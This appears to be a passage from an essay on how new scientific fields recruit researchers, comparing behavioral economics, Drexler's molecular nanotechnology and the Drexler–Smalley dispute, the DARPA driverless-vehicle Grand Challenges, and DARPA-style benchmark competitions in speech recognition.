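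The founders gave up several things to reach this audience. Sloan's original 1984 plan was to develop Simon's approach and also to study anomalies and the formal models that could explain them. By 1985 the second half had taken over. Simon would have replaced utility maximisation, whereas Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler kept it as the standard for rational choice and denied only that it describes how people actually choose. Heukelom (2012), in *Three explanations for the Kahneman-Tversky programme of the 1970s*, calls this a friendly criticism and considers it one reason for their success. Thaler also stayed away from policy for years so that economists would see the work as science and not politics.

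Simon and Katona's refusal to compromise may not be the only reason they failed, because the timing was different too. Simon attacked economics when economists were growing more confident in its foundations, while Thaler's generation arrived when several of the field's main research programmes were in trouble and economists were turning to empirical work. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the difference in outcome was due to strategy.

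### How much economics changed

On entry and retention the programme did very well, and on agenda change there is plenty of evidence that economists accepted the subject.

- **Prizes.** Kahneman won the economics Nobel in 2002, sharing it with Vernon Smith, and Thaler won in 2017.
- **Publications.** Jensen, in *Maps of behavioral economics*, reports a dramatic rise since the mid-2000s, both in the number of publications and in their share of the literature. The field also spread abroad. American economists without European co-authors wrote about 75 per cent of its articles in the 1980s and 30 per cent by the end of the 2010s.
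- **Teaching and posts.** Camerer recalls that by 1998 or 2000 there were enough good papers to teach a doctoral course, which was less true in 1994. Behavioral economists now hold posts at the most prestigious universities.
- **Classification.** In 2008 the standard system for sorting economics papers gained a code for behavioral economics.
- **Policy.** Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008, about changing how choices are presented without restricting them. By 2017 the OECD had counted 202 institutions that applied behavioral research to public policy.

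The core of economics changed less. The NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior* notes that many departments' core courses did not reflect the growth of behavioral economics, and that little work in macroeconomics used it. The page describes a research project meant to fill this gap, so the foundation had a reason to stress it. But Foster (2018), an economist who wants better theory, similarly finds that academic economists still teach fundamentally the same basic account of decision-making.

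### Whether psychology survived the move

Critics have objected that the recruits brought very little psychology with them. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, asked whether the field is "neoclassical economics in disguise" ("neoclassical" is the usual name for the standard theory). In prospect theory, for example, the decision-maker still calculates a value for every option, using a few added quantities such as the weight on losses, and picks the highest. The theory may predict choices better, but hardly anyone thinks people do these sums in their heads. Berg and Gigerenzer wanted economists to observe much more carefully how successful decision-makers actually decide.

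Bhide makes a similar complaint about finance, where researchers often mentioned feelings or biases only loosely and Thaler's columns sometimes offered no explanation at all. Thaler himself has said that among economists in the field only George Loewenstein "has really created much new psychology". Loewenstein had wanted to call it "psychological economics", but Thaler preferred "behavioral economics". (Heukelom (2011), in *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics*, quotes Loewenstein as glad that Thaler won, because the name is catchier.)

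Thaler (2016) replies that economists need two kinds of theory, one for how a rational person should choose and one for predicting what people do. He would keep the first as an essential building block and add descriptive theories based on data. Heukelom's 2014 history of the field partly supports him. Heukelom argues that economists now build theories on behavioural assumptions they can test directly, which would be a real change in what counts as a good theory.

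Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the question the programme was meant to answer. It answered the question of whether people choose as the theory assumes, and economists largely accepted the answer, but most recruits stopped before working out how people actually make decisions. Wanner saw this danger in 1992, when he told participants that they had so far mainly demonstrated exceptions to standard models, though his reviewers thought the participants had also developed a small set of explanations.

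The evidence for the later policy work is weaker than the evidence for the mug experiment. Svorenčík and Truc cite a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues, who concluded that no evidence for nudging remains after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Some nudges may still work, because this result is an average and the effects seem to vary widely between settings. The analysis also didn't directly test whether owners overvalue mugs. But much of the original research used students in rich Western countries, so it is uncertain how far either set of results applies elsewhere.

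Loewenstein, who joined the Sloan and Russell Sage programme early in his career, has become one of the critics. In 2022 he and the psychologist Nick Chater called the results of behavioral policies "disappointingly modest". They argued that researchers' focus on individual choices had drawn attention away from changes to the systems in which people choose, and they blamed themselves as much as anyone.

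## Molecular nanotechnology and the chemists

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler asked chemists to help design machines that would build things by moving molecules into exact positions. He called the subject nanotechnology, and his target question was whether such machines are possible and how to make them. Behavioral economists had recruited with experiments that any economist could rerun, but Drexler had no such experiments to offer chemists. Governments later spent heavily on research under the name nanotechnology, but most of it addressed other questions.

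### Building by position

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, so the product depends on which parts of the molecules react most readily. Drexler's machines would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and make it react there, a process he calls mechanosynthesis. In one of his schemes for adding carbon to an object, a device pushes a carbon-bearing molecule into a strained double bond. The device then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the carbon to it, and pulls to break the other.

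In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, he described factories the size of a desktop or larger, with molecular motors, gearboxes and conveyors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), he calculated that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that a factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

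A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that performs a million operations a second completes 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to assemble a kilogram in that time. Drexler therefore relies on factories that can build more factories.

The US government defines nanotechnology much more broadly than Drexler did, as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Its definition includes carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that image single atoms. Neither is what Drexler meant, because neither can build large objects to order.

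### Prizes and books

The physicist Richard Feynman made the first attempt to recruit people. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), a talk he gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959, he invited his colleagues to enter a new field, the control of matter on a very small scale. He ended by offering two $1,000 prizes, one for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch across and the other for shrinking a page of text to 1/25,000 of its height and width, so that only an electron microscope could read it.

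Inventors brought Feynman many motors, most of them far too big, according to Engineering and Science. Within a year William McLellan, a 35-year-old engineer, brought him one that met the specification. McLellan had spent two and a half months on it, using tools that included toothpicks and a watchmaker's lathe, Pasadena Now reports. Feynman paid him but warned him not to "start writing small", because Feynman had since married and bought a house. Live Science's *Richard Feynman gives a fun little lecture* includes the letter. Nobody claimed the other prize until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square six thousandths of a millimetre across. Physics Today's *Feynman's incentive prizes* gives his supervisor's account.

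The motor prize drew plenty of entrants, but it rewarded small size, which a skilled craftsman could achieve with existing tools. A cube 1/64 of an inch across is still more than a million atoms wide. Winning the text prize took newer technology, but it didn't require placing atoms either.

Drexler's first contribution was much closer to a bridge. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that once scientists could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision. Protein design could have been an entry problem for biochemists, but in 1981 they did not yet know how to design proteins.

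He then turned to the general public. *Engines of Creation* described molecular machines that would let people colonise the solar system and live almost indefinitely, and warned that self-replicating ones could threaten all life. With Christine Peterson he founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. From 1993 the institute awarded Feynman Prizes for recent research. It also offered a Grand Prize of $250,000, still unclaimed, to whoever first built both a robotic arm that fits in a cube 100 nanometres across and a simple calculating device that fits in a cube 50 nanometres across. Because the regular prizes went to work that researchers were already doing and the Grand Prize required a large part of the target technology, neither gave chemists a first step from their current work towards that technology.

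### The name becomes government policy

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech in January 2000, in a speech that invoked Feynman's talk. The American Institute of Physics reproduced the passage. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) gives the request for the next financial year as $497 million, up from $270 million. About 70 per cent of the new money was for university research. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress had ordered, explains that the initiative coordinated what government agencies funded and did not award grants itself.

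Some accounts merge the initiative with a law passed almost four years later. Muehlhauser, for example, writes that President George W. Bush created the initiative in 2003 and that Drexler was largely excluded. The documents give this order:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 January 2000 | Clinton announces the initiative |
| April 2000 | Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, warns of nanotechnology's dangers in *Wired* |
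| September 2001 | The chemist Richard Smalley publishes his objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* |
| 1 December 2003 | *Chemical & Engineering News* prints an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley |
| 3 December 2003 | The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) becomes law |

The public quarrel may have helped keep Drexler's ideas out of later programmes, but it came too late to explain the initiative's original design. Smalley could have influenced that design in private, since he had promoted a national research effort for about a decade.

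The New Atlantis (2004), in an article sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians believed they were investing in his version of nanotechnology. If so, the target question helped raise money for the more tractable work, which is the reverse of what a bridge strategy intends. However, what lawmakers had in mind is hard to establish, and such a budget could also have appealed to them for ordinary industrial reasons.

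The budget gives some indirect evidence that much of the research was old work under a new name. The $270 million that agencies already counted as nanotechnology in 2000 was 54 per cent of the request for 2001, and the White House said that the initiative built on existing programmes. The label was being used more broadly even before then. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, used "molecular nanotechnology" for a field with more than $1 billion of investment a year, which can't have been spending on assemblers.

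These figures reflect how people classified research, so they don't distinguish researchers who took up a new question from those who only reworded their grant applications. Measuring the difference would require following the same laboratories from the late 1990s onwards and comparing their experiments as well as their titles. Good measurements of this kind are lacking, so the common claim that chemists and materials scientists relabelled their work is plausible, but the extent of the relabelling is unknown.

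### Drexler and Smalley

Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He made two objections to assemblers. The first was that a machine would have to hold every nearby atom to control a reaction, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The second was that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them.

Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. He pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in cells, as proof that molecules can be positioned without gripping each atom. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two argued about this.

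Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it counted against Drexler. Enzymes and ribosomes need water, he said, so they cannot make steel, silicon or anything else that water would ruin. He challenged Drexler to describe an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, and said chemists had failed to find one for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. Each atom would not need its own finger to hold it, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Engineers would choose reactions that work under these conditions and design the factory to tolerate failed parts.

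Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move along a particular path. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be very short. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on his experience as a chemist, but only experiments could show how long the list is. Smalley went too far when he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work.

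Smalley also wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. The book therefore brought one of the world's leading chemists into the field, but he studied carbon nanotubes and became Drexler's best-known opponent on the target question.

### The official review

The 2003 Act required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves as they jostle about, the way water molecules do when ice crystals form. Drexler was proposing a different kind of manufacturing, so the National Research Council committee chose to consider that as well.

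It found that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but runs into trouble with complicated ones, because nothing corrects the mistakes. Suppose each part goes wrong with probability *p*. A product with *n* parts is then perfect with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

With one error per million parts, a product with a million parts has no errors 37 per cent of the time. With ten million parts, this happens about once in 22,000 times. A practical factory therefore has to detect errors, discard bad components or tolerate some failures.

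The committee pointed to a few relevant experiments. In the 1990s researchers in Illinois used a fine probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 an Australian team used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites. These experiments were slow and very difficult. The committee did not find a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which turned out well, and to designs for space elevators, which nobody has built.

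The committee also said that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, twenty years after he published *Engines of Creation*. It recommended small experiments that would test a key principle and have immediate value, which are in effect entry problems.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy noted that the society discussed them on only two pages, cited very little, and seemed to have in mind the assemblers proposed in 1986 rather than the factories proposed later.

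### Why so few chemists came

Muehlhauser suspects that Drexler and his allies hurt their own prospects, and he sees the same pattern in cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates of both fields sought media attention before they had done much technical work. This irritated chemists and cryobiologists, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, who then kept them out.

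The exclusion was harsher in cryonics. According to a cryonicist's history, cryobiologists called its advocates frauds, changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this author may be biased, and says he is very unsure whether any of this slowed either field.

The evidence that nanotechnology's advocates disparaged established fields is mixed. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* calls mechanical engineering "still mired in the grease and crudity of conventional technology", and its *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* suggests that chemists would achieve more impressive results if they redirected some of their effort. Chemists might well have found this annoying, but it was much milder than Smalley's remark that Drexler lived in "a pretend world". Publicity also brought Smalley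 into the field, so it can't have been purely harmful. Drexler had published a technical paper five years before his popular book, although he had no experiments to go with it.

Muehlhauser acknowledges a simpler explanation, that the fields stayed small because their central claims may not have been feasible. Nobody has shown that Drexler's factories are physically impossible, and Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes from an interview with the scientist Adam Marblestone describe them as apparently compatible with known physics. But they were infeasible in practice, because the tools did not exist. Even a chemist whom *Nanosystems* had completely convinced in 1992 could not have gone into the laboratory and built a component. In Fujimura's terms, the problem was not doable, and more polite advocacy would not have changed that.

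I find this second kind of infeasibility the most convincing reason why so few chemists joined. Muehlhauser's explanation could still be right, because hostility may have kept away the money and skilled people that can make a problem doable. Cryonics does not help decide between the two explanations either, because its supporters had poor relations with scientists in neighbouring fields and also made a claim that nobody could test.

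### Protein design and DNA as late progress

Beckstead (2014) records Drexler's complaint that research mostly pursued shorter-term aims. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, described the technology as still in its early stages, with no unified discipline, and found that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also reports relatively little investment in the field. There is little sign that this changed in 2025 or 2026, and there is still no working nanofactory.

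The first step in Drexler's 1981 plan has gone much better. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, twenty years after he and Brian Kuhlman received one of Foresight's Feynman Prizes. In a technique called DNA origami, researchers can also fold DNA into planned shapes by mixing a long strand with short ones that pin chosen parts of it together. Drexler had already counted protein engineering as progress towards his goal in his letters to Smalley, so he did not change his criteria after it succeeded.

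Whether it is progress on the target question depends on the next step. Drexler has proposed a molecular printer that would work in liquid, with a head that moves about a nanometre at a time. Because the printer would be made of floppy biological molecules, heat would shake it too much for it to place small molecules accurately. He would use it to build stiffer machines, then use those to build the factories. Open Philanthropy reports that the physicist Richard Jones, who also favours starting with biological materials, thinks it is completely unclear how anyone would get from the soft machines to the hard ones.

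Protein design and DNA origami therefore count as progress on the route Drexler prefers, but they don't answer Smalley's question about chemistry without water. Protein designers can earn credit for new medicines and enzymes, so they have little reason to attempt the harder step.

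## The DARPA Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles

The DARPA Grand Challenges were races for driverless vehicles that the US military's research agency held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. DARPA offered inducement prizes, as Feynman had, but for a much harder task, and no existing vehicle could have won the first race. The races drew hundreds of teams, and some competitors later started the driverless taxi industry. The armed forces, for whom DARPA ran the races, gained much less.

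### What Congress wanted and what DARPA offered

In a defence law for the 2001 financial year, Congress set a goal of making one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA's target question was therefore how to build military vehicles that drive themselves. Its entry problem, which carried a $1 million prize, was to get a vehicle across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with no human help.

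DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists recruitment among the event's three goals. One goal was to get more people working on driverless ground vehicles, and another was to enlist innovators who would not normally work on a military problem. DARPA wrote the 2004 rules to support these goals. Teams could not use federal money, and federal employees could take part only in their own time. Fulton and Pransky (2004), in *DARPA Grand Challenge*, describe the race as the first time in 45 years that the agency had gone beyond its usual contractors and appealed to the public.

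The few research groups already working on such vehicles were mostly trying to understand difficult terrain. Their prototypes moved very slowly, and the groups assumed faster computers would eventually speed them up. The military needed an average of 15 to 20 miles an hour. DARPA instead demanded that speed from the start and made navigation easier by providing closely spaced GPS waypoints along dirt roads. A newcomer could skip one of the hardest research questions, how to plan a route through unknown country, and still do something the specialists could not.

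### The first race

DARPA received 106 applications and selected 15 teams for the race on 13 March 2004, two of which withdrew at the start. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it ran off a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle, and a third flipped over at its first right-angled turn. A high school team's entry hit a wall in the starting area. DARPA did not award the $1 million prize, but it said the next day that it would hold a second race and later doubled the prize.

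### How the contest worked

The design had four main parts, which DARPA had largely settled by 2005.

1. DARPA set a pass-or-fail goal. A vehicle finished within ten hours or it didn't, and the fastest finisher won, so no panel had to judge whose approach was most promising. Teams learned the exact route two hours before the start, too late to rehearse it.
2. DARPA narrowed the field in stages. In 2005, 195 teams applied and 136 sent in a video. DARPA's staff visited 118 of them to watch the vehicle drive a 200-metre test course, invited 43 to a week of trials at a speedway, and let 23 race. A weak team found out early, before it had spent as much as a finalist.
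3. Every team that got far enough had to write a technical paper, and DARPA published the papers. Competitors could therefore learn from designs that lost. DARPA also held conferences where people looked for teammates and sponsors.
4. The second race came only 19 months after the first. Teams that had failed in 2004 still had vehicles to improve and a recent list of things that had gone wrong.

No comparable contest used a different design, so nobody can say how much each part of this one contributed. In its report to Congress on the second race, DARPA (2006) counted 35 returning teams and 160 new ones. Only about a third of the 2004 applicants came back, so repeating the race quickly did more to attract newcomers than to retain earlier applicants. The publicity probably helped, since anyone who watched the first race could see that the experts had not solved the problem.

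### The second race

On 8 October 2005, 22 of the 23 vehicles got further than the best one had in 2004, and five completed the 132-mile course.

| Vehicle or team | Who built it | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanley | Stanford University, with Volkswagen | 19.1 mph |
| Sandstorm | Carnegie Mellon | 18.6 mph |
| Highlander | Carnegie Mellon | 18.2 mph |
| Gray Team | A small team from Louisiana | 17.5 mph |
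| TerraMax | Oshkosh, a maker of military trucks | 10.2 mph |

TerraMax spent the night in the desert with its engine running and exceeded the time limit. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reported that many AI experts considered the result of the race a bigger achievement than the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion.

Stanford's team was one of the new ones, formed in July 2004. But its leader, Sebastian Thrun, ran it from the university's AI laboratory and was already a well-known roboticist. DARPA's figure of 160 is therefore a count of teams new to the contest, and some of their members had worked on robots for years.

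### Why software decided the race

Before each desert race, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that the Stanford team therefore concluded that it should treat navigation as a software problem. DARPA supplied 2,935 waypoints, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch, so the vehicle did not have to choose a route. Officials also paused a slower vehicle whenever a faster one caught up, so no vehicle had to handle moving traffic. The vehicles still had to find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

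Stanley had five lasers on its roof, tilted down to scan the ground ahead. The simplest version of its software counted a patch of ground as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold *δ* of 15 centimetres. This test wrongly marked 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as an obstacle, because the vehicle pitched and rolled and its estimate of its own tilt was slightly off. At a distance of 30 metres, a tilt error of half a degree shifts a point's measured height by 30 × tan(0.5°), or about 26 centimetres, so the software can mistake flat road for an obstacle.

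Better tilt sensors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team noticed instead that the error grew with the time between two measurements, and rewrote the test in terms of probability. The software now marked an obstacle only if

*P*(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the two measured heights and *α* is a chosen level of confidence. The variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the time between the measurements, so the software gave less weight to a gap between an old point and a new one.

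The software chose *δ*, *α* and the other settings using data from a person driving Stanley over clear ground. It treated the ground the vehicle had crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then changed one setting at a time and kept each change that improved its labels. On separate test data, the rate of false obstacles fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 per cent, so the software was still detecting obstacles.

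Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres. That was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35. The software therefore learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for the same colours further ahead in a camera image, often as far as 70 metres. It updated these colours continually, and in one trial it adapted from pavement to grass in under a second. Stanley used the camera only to choose its speed, slowing to 25 miles an hour when the image did not show 40 metres of clear road.

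DARPA called the contest "in large measure a software race", which is supported by the fact that all 23 vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing. It is less certain how much of Stanford's win came from machine learning. Its vehicle, Stanley, beat Sandstorm by only 11 minutes, and David Stavens, one of Stanford's lead developers, credited rigorous testing, according to FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007). The Gray Team came fourth with three laser units and a small budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Money isn't everything to mastering the Grand Challenge*.

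Much of the software also rested on research that governments had funded since the 1980s. Thrun and his colleagues cite a long history of work on finding roads in camera images. They compare their use of a human driver with Dean Pomerleau's earlier work at Carnegie Mellon, where he trained a neural network to steer from examples of a person driving. Chris Urmson, the director of technology for Carnegie Mellon's 2007 entry, told FCW that the vehicle drew on years of traditionally funded work, and that prizes should not take money from fundamental research. The prize got people to combine and improve methods that mostly existed already, something chemists could not have done for the Foresight Institute's Grand Prize.

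### What the race cost

DARPA spent about $7.8 million on running the 2005 race, plus the $2 million prize. Divided among the applicants, that comes to

($7.8 million + $2 million) / 195 ≈ $50,000 per team

or about $61,000 for each new team. But applying took little effort. A better measure is the cost per semi-finalist, since those teams had working vehicles, and that was about $228,000. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members between them, so DARPA paid less than $10,000 for each person.

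DARPA later released a list of contest budgets that includes $21.0 million for the Grand Challenge, though the amount spent may differ. Even if this budget covers both desert races, it raises the cost to about $70,000 per application.

These figures exclude what the teams and their sponsors spent, and DARPA published no total for that. Stanford had about 50 people and support from Volkswagen, Intel, Red Bull, a venture capital firm and a start-up called Android. If each of the 1,000 semi-finalists gave three months of work worth $20,000, their labour alone would have been worth $20 million, twice what DARPA spent. The contest was cheap for DARPA largely because the entrants bore most of the cost and only one team won prize money.

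### The Urban Challenge

DARPA acknowledged that the desert race had not tested driving among people and other vehicles, which a military convoy has to do. Its third contest, in November 2007, brought the entry problem closer to the target question. Vehicles had to complete 60 miles of supply missions in a mock city, obeying California traffic rules among other moving vehicles.

Thirty-six of 89 teams qualified for the semi-final, according to Auburn University's *Auburn team semifinalists for DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007). Eleven reached the final and six finished. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) lists the prizes as $2 million for Carnegie Mellon, $1 million for Stanford and $500,000 for Virginia Tech.

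DARPA also changed its funding, giving 11 teams grants of up to $1 million each, about $10.7 million in all, in return for limited rights to their technology. It later took back half of Raytheon's grant. Under terms DARPA announced in 2006, each unfunded team that reached the semi-final received $50,000. All three prizewinners held grants. Ernest Hall, who led an unfunded team at the University of Cincinnati, complained that he was trying to do with $10,000 what others were doing with $1 million. But money may not have decided the result, because DARPA had given the grants to teams it already thought were strong.

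Fewer than half as many teams entered as in 2005. City driving was a harder task, and the grants may have persuaded small teams that they had no chance. Congress had also let DARPA's authority to award cash prizes lapse, so for a time the winners could expect only trophies, according to PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from a Princeton team. DARPA later offered cash prizes again.

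### Where the competitors went

Thrun went on to launch Google's driverless car project, now the company Waymo, and Carnegie Mellon alumni helped start its rivals Cruise and Zoox (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). Urmson also joined Google and later led the project. Two brothers who ran Velodyne, a maker of home audio equipment, entered the desert races and developed a spinning laser sensor. By 2007 they were selling it to other contestants, and it became standard equipment in the industry at $75,000 per unit.

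By mid-2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week and had driven 96 million miles with no one at the wheel. Other companies did worse. In December 2024, for example, General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's taxi service.

The armed forces fell far short of the goal of having one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In a review published a year before the deadline, DARPA (2014) cited Oshkosh's TerraMax and work by TORC Robotics, a company with roots in Virginia Tech's team, but these were development projects for the Marine Corps rather than a fleet.

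Most of the recruits had never adopted the military goal, so this was not goal displacement in the usual sense. Stanford's team wrote in its technical paper for the 2005 race that it hoped to make ordinary driving safer, and DARPA welcomed entrants with civilian aims. When Google and the carmakers offered to pay for that work, the recruits could pursue their own target question with far more money. The contest did little to favour teams that shared DARPA's aim. Oshkosh wanted to supply soldiers, so it built TerraMax for reliability, and the vehicle came last of the five finishers in a race that rewarded speed.

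The military might have missed the deadline even if the recruits had focused on its vehicles. A combat vehicle may have to cross open country under fire, while a driverless taxi works on roads that its operator has mapped in detail. Congress had also set the date before any vehicle could finish even the desert course.

### DARPA's interest in success

Most of the detailed evidence about the races comes from DARPA, which had reason to describe them favourably. Its authority to award prizes was due to expire in September 2007, and only Congress, which received its reports, could renew it. DARPA declared the 2004 race a success although nobody won. To show that it had reached new people, it cited more than 450 television segments, 45 million hits on its websites and 200 emails from people interested in the next race. It said that many participants had never worked on driverless vehicles or for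 the military, but did not say how many.

On the *Grand Challenge* page of its online history, DARPA credits the races with helping to create the "mindset and research community" behind driverless cars. But in its ten-year review, the agency conceded that the effects are not easy to quantify. Sensors and computers were improving anyway, and carmakers had their own reasons to automate driving.

Still, anyone could check how far the vehicles drove, and the competitors' later careers are public record. Without the contest, it is also hard to explain why an audio company started making laser sensors, or why Thrun assembled a desert racing team four months after the first race. The industry probably developed some years earlier because of the prize, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

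### DARPA's later contests

DARPA's later contests cost more, and prizes made up a smaller part of the spending. DARPA budgeted $91.6 million for the Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, in which robots had to do jobs in a simulated disaster. The final prizes came to $3.5 million, about 4 per cent of the budget. Much of the rest went directly to teams or paid for shared equipment. The equipment included humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics and improvements to Gazebo, a free robot simulator, so a newcomer no longer had to build a robot to take part.

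Industry drew people away from this contest before it ended. Schaft, a Japanese company that Google had just bought, won the trials in December 2013 but withdrew from the final to work on commercial products. Google's parent company closed it in 2018. Robotics researchers still use Gazebo, so in this case the shared tools lasted longer than the leading team.

The Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had a budget of $57.1 million. Competitors built programs that found and repaired flaws in other software with no human help. DARPA wanted to bring together academics who analyse programs and hackers who already competed in security tournaments. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to August 2025, teams used language models for a similar task, and Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. (DARPA's list shows only $4.7 million for this contest, less than the prizes at its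 final, so the entry must be incomplete.)

Some of the same competitors came back. Shellphish, a hacking team with academic roots, took third place in 2016 and reached the 2025 final. Trail of Bits, a security company that had entered the earlier contest, came second in 2025. This is better evidence of a lasting community than anything from the Robotics Challenge, but DARPA was only partly responsible for that community. Security researchers had held their own tournaments for years before DARPA offered them a prize, and they kept meeting at them during the seven years between its two contests.

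## ImageNet and benchmark competitions

DARPA used a much cheaper kind of contest to revive speech recognition research seventeen years before its first desert race. It gave competing teams the same recordings to train their programs on, then scored the programs on new recordings. The method spread to research on written language and then to computer vision, where the ImageNet benchmark helped neural networks become the dominant technique in AI.

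### How a benchmark works

Most machine-learning benchmarks have four parts.

1. **Training data.** The organisers publish examples with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. Competitors use these to train their programs.
2. **A hidden test set.** The organisers keep back the answers to a second set of examples, so a program that has only memorised the first set will do badly.
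3. **One score.** A computer marks every entry in the same way.
4. **A public ranking.** Everyone can see which method did best and by how much.

### DARPA and speech recognition

From the early 1960s DARPA funded AI research mostly through large grants to a few universities. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how this changed, drawing on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. In the early decades it helped to have the right teacher. Edward Feigenbaum, an insider, recalled that a student of Herbert Simon or Marvin Minsky was "in". Many programme managers could not judge the work themselves, so they watched how nervous the speakers looked and how other grant-holders reacted.

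By the mid-1980s AI had lost much of its funding, and speech recognition had been in disrepute for longer. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) quotes Bell Labs executive John Pierce on the typical project: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment."

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition in which the team with the most accurate program would win the grant and every team would have to reveal its methods. Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, ran the first one, on speech recognition, in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules about speech. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another, then picks the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, and the next year it easily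 beat a larger field.

Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, says that DARPA began these programmes by consulting researchers about the task and publishing the rules. The government's standards institute, NIST, wrote the marking software and released it at the start, but withheld the final test data. After the results came out, the teams met to explain their methods. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". But because anyone could run the marking software, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

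Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the first ones to the late 1950s. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that researchers working on document search had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s. DARPA's contribution was to tie funding to benchmark scores. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme in this area could have won American funding at the time.

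### Did benchmarks bring people in?

Koch and Peterson claim that benchmarks allowed the field to "rapidly integrate talent". This is plausible, because a newcomer now needed only a good score and no longer had to choose a side in arguments about the nature of intelligence or impress the right professor. In Fujimura's terms, benchmarks made the problem doable at all three levels, since they supplied the data, needed little equipment and produced results that funders accepted. However, Koch and Peterson don't count the newcomers, so their claim rests on how the system worked and what people remember of it.

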